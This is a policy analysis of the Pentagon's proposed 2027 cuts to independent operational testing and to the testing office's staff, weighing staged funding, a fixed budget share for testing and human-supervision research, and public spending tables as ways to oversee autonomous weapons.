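The Pentagon wants to spend much less on independent testing. Its account for operational testing received $336.1 million in 2026, and the 2027 request is $112.4 million, a cut of two-thirds. The Department of War lists three lines in the account:

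| Line | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing oversight | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire testing (how weapons and vehicles stand up to real munitions) | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Test activities and analyses | 76.5 | 0 |

The cut could be smaller than it looks, because some of the money seems likely to move to another budget line. The budget for defence-wide research includes a new $9.0 million line called Live Fire Testing, which has the same number as the testing office's live-fire line except for the suffix that identifies the organisation. The new line would replace only 4% of the $223.8 million that the account would lose, and live-fire money would still fall by 81% across the two lines.

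Meanwhile, funding for test technology is rising fast. The budget line for test and evaluation science and technology rises from $1,674.1 million in 2026, including reconciliation money, to a requested $3,834.1 million. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's March 2023 *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023) showed only $250.2 million planned for 2027. A second line, for investment in test facilities, rises from $807.5 million to $1,153.8 million. Together the two lines would gain about $2.5 billion, 11 times what the testing office would lose.

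The budget tables show no transfer from DOT&E, the testing office, to either line, though increases this large could hide one. Some of the money may well meet a real need. DOT&E has itself called for better ranges for testing long-range, networked attacks, and it wants to develop shared facilities with the Test Resource Management Center, which manages both lines.

But that center is not independent of the people developing the weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May that it is now under his leadership, along with DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit. New ranges and instruments can produce more data about a drone, but they don't make anyone outside the development chain responsible for judging it. The budget line that would fall to zero paid partly for modernising test policy and methods across the department, according to HigherGov's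 *Operational Test Activities and Analyses*. Even the main oversight line would get 26% less than the $137.8 million the Department of Defense planned for 2027 in its 2025 budget request.

The account mainly pays for outside checks on the work of the Army, Navy and Air Force's own test teams, so it doesn't cover all operational testing.

### Fewer testers

The staff cuts came first, in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons, and that the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is most of the $348.7 million the whole account received in 2025.

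Sources disagree about how many civilians the office had before the cut to 30. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites 126 authorised civilian positions, the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89, and Military Times reported 82 civilians at work. These figures put the cut between 63% and 76%. By January 2026 the number of civilian positions had risen to 45, but the land warfare team still had only 5 of its earlier 19, and the air warfare team had 6 of 14.

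GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in subjects they did not know. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the data and Hegseth had ended contractor support. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports particular gaps in electronic warfare, which matter here because jamming is one of the best arguments for autonomous weapons. The office oversaw 173 programs in 2025, down from 265 the year before, though some left the list because they had finished testing or ended.

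Hegseth defends the wider overhaul of weapons buying as a deliberate trade. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Troops can die because a weapon they badly need arrives late, just as they can die because it is faulty. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but feared losing an independent check. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. It found no confirmed case, but that is weak reassurance when fewer testers are looking.

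Congress has mildly resisted the cut so far. A law passed for 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The spending bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) drafted in June would give the office $127.4 million, $15 million more than the request but 62% less than in 2026.

### Releasing money in stages

More testing achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. In 2022 the IVAS headset did worse than soldiers' usual equipment in an operational test, and the Army still went on to buy a second batch of 5,000. Staged funding makes each round of money depend on the results of the previous test.

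American law already does this once for the largest programs, which cannot go beyond low-rate production until the testing office finishes its evaluation, as HigherGov explains. Congress sometimes adds conditions for a particular weapon. The House's defence policy bill for 2027 would limit construction of a new battleship until officials certify that its technology is ready, and would keep trainee pilots out of the T-7 jet until testing and repairs are complete, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

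A ministry developing a drone that proposes its own targets could first pay for a few dozen prototypes. It would fund several hundred drones only if operators caught, say, 75% of the errors testers had planted in the drone's target lists, and full production only after a trial with jamming and decoys. Officials would have to set the pass mark before the test, which the Army never did for soldiers' acceptance of IVAS. They would also have to run the machines at wartime speed, because a test in which operators catch 80% of errors at 600 actions an hour doesn't show how many they would catch at 6,000.

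One objection is that the most relevant programs can avoid the gate, because many new systems use the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. Congress gave the testing office $10.6 million in 2024 to watch these programs more closely, but in February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of about 110. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid testing, and applying the gate only to slower programs would give them a reason to do so.

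Delay is a more serious objection. If a drone's design is out of date in three months, a six-month test is useless. Smaller batches and shorter tests would help. So would involving testers while engineers are still changing the design, as GAO recommended in a December 2025 report. The Pentagon accepted seven of that report's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, but according to Warren's office it had acted on none of them by August. Staged funding also needs enough testers to keep the queue short. With 45 civilians, the office could become the bottleneck its critics already say it is.

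Congress can also misuse funding conditions. A section of the Senate's bill, which Bill Sponsor also lists, would withhold money for certain test instruments until the Pentagon reports on a common design for testing uncrewed boats. The condition may lead to better instruments, but testers could have fewer of them until the report arrives.

### A fixed share for testing and teaming research

A government could instead require a set percentage of autonomy funding to go to independent testing and to research on how people supervise machines. At five per cent, the $1 billion discretionary request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would provide $50 million, and the group's full $54.6 billion request would provide $2.7 billion, about 24 times the request for the whole operational testing account. Oversight would then grow along with N, which seems right given the arithmetic on review time.

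The United States has long done something similar for small companies. Federal agencies with large research budgets have had to reserve a share for them, 3.2% under the main program in recent years. A budget sheet from the Office of the Secretary of Defense (2015) records a $1.97 million transfer from the test technology line to small-business programs. The rule works in that the money moves every year without anyone having to argue for it again, but in this case it came out of testing.

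Operational testing has no such protection. Its account falls from about 0.23% of discretionary defence research funding in 2026 to 0.05% in the 2027 request. Keeping the 2026 share would take $507 million.

Any percentage is arbitrary, however. A drone that photographs bridges needs less supervision research than one that attacks trucks, but a flat rate sets the same share for both. Program managers would also relabel existing work to meet the quota. A narrow definition reduces relabeling, for example one that counts only trials measuring how many errors operators catch, or work like the House bill's pilot program on verifying who authorised a consequential action.

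The share would be easier to defend if it depended on the job. A program that plans to increase the number of actions tenfold would have to explain how it will pay for the extra reviewers or provide test results showing that it doesn't need them.

### Reporting the split

Neither staged funding nor a fixed share works well if nobody can see the totals. The simplest reform would be to publish a yearly table of spending on autonomy, teaming, augmentation and independent testing.

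The Pentagon already does this for the Golden Dome missile shield, a program it wants to promote. The shield has its own account in the research budget, with separate lines for the Army, the Air Force, DARPA and others, and separate totals for research, purchases and operations. Cost is a weak objection, since preparing the whole list of research lines cost about $40,000 in 2026, according to the document itself. Sorting thousands of projects into new categories would cost more.

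Overlap between categories is harder to deal with. If officials had to label an uncrewed escort as either autonomy or teaming, they would pick whichever was in favour that year. They could instead give it both labels and publish the amount counted twice. The totals would still leave out classified programs.

A table limited to research would also miss machines and software that the military buys with other money. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that headquarters buy most of their AI planning software from the accounts that pay for training and maintenance. He wants Congress to create a dedicated budget line for it, though a protected line would leave commanders less freedom to move money in a crisis. He acknowledges that his company, Onebrief, sells such software. Whatever the merits of his proposal, software bought this way can raise N without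 appearing in any count of autonomy research.

The Pentagon now publishes less about how its weapons perform. On 30 July 2026 the testing office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The department said enemies could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). That worry is reasonable for some details, such as which kind of jamming defeats a particular drone. But the law requires an unclassified version of each report, and Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that Congress has traditionally used the reports when deciding what to fund. A table showing spending and the number of autonomous systems that passed, failed or skipped an independent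 test would be of very little use to an enemy.
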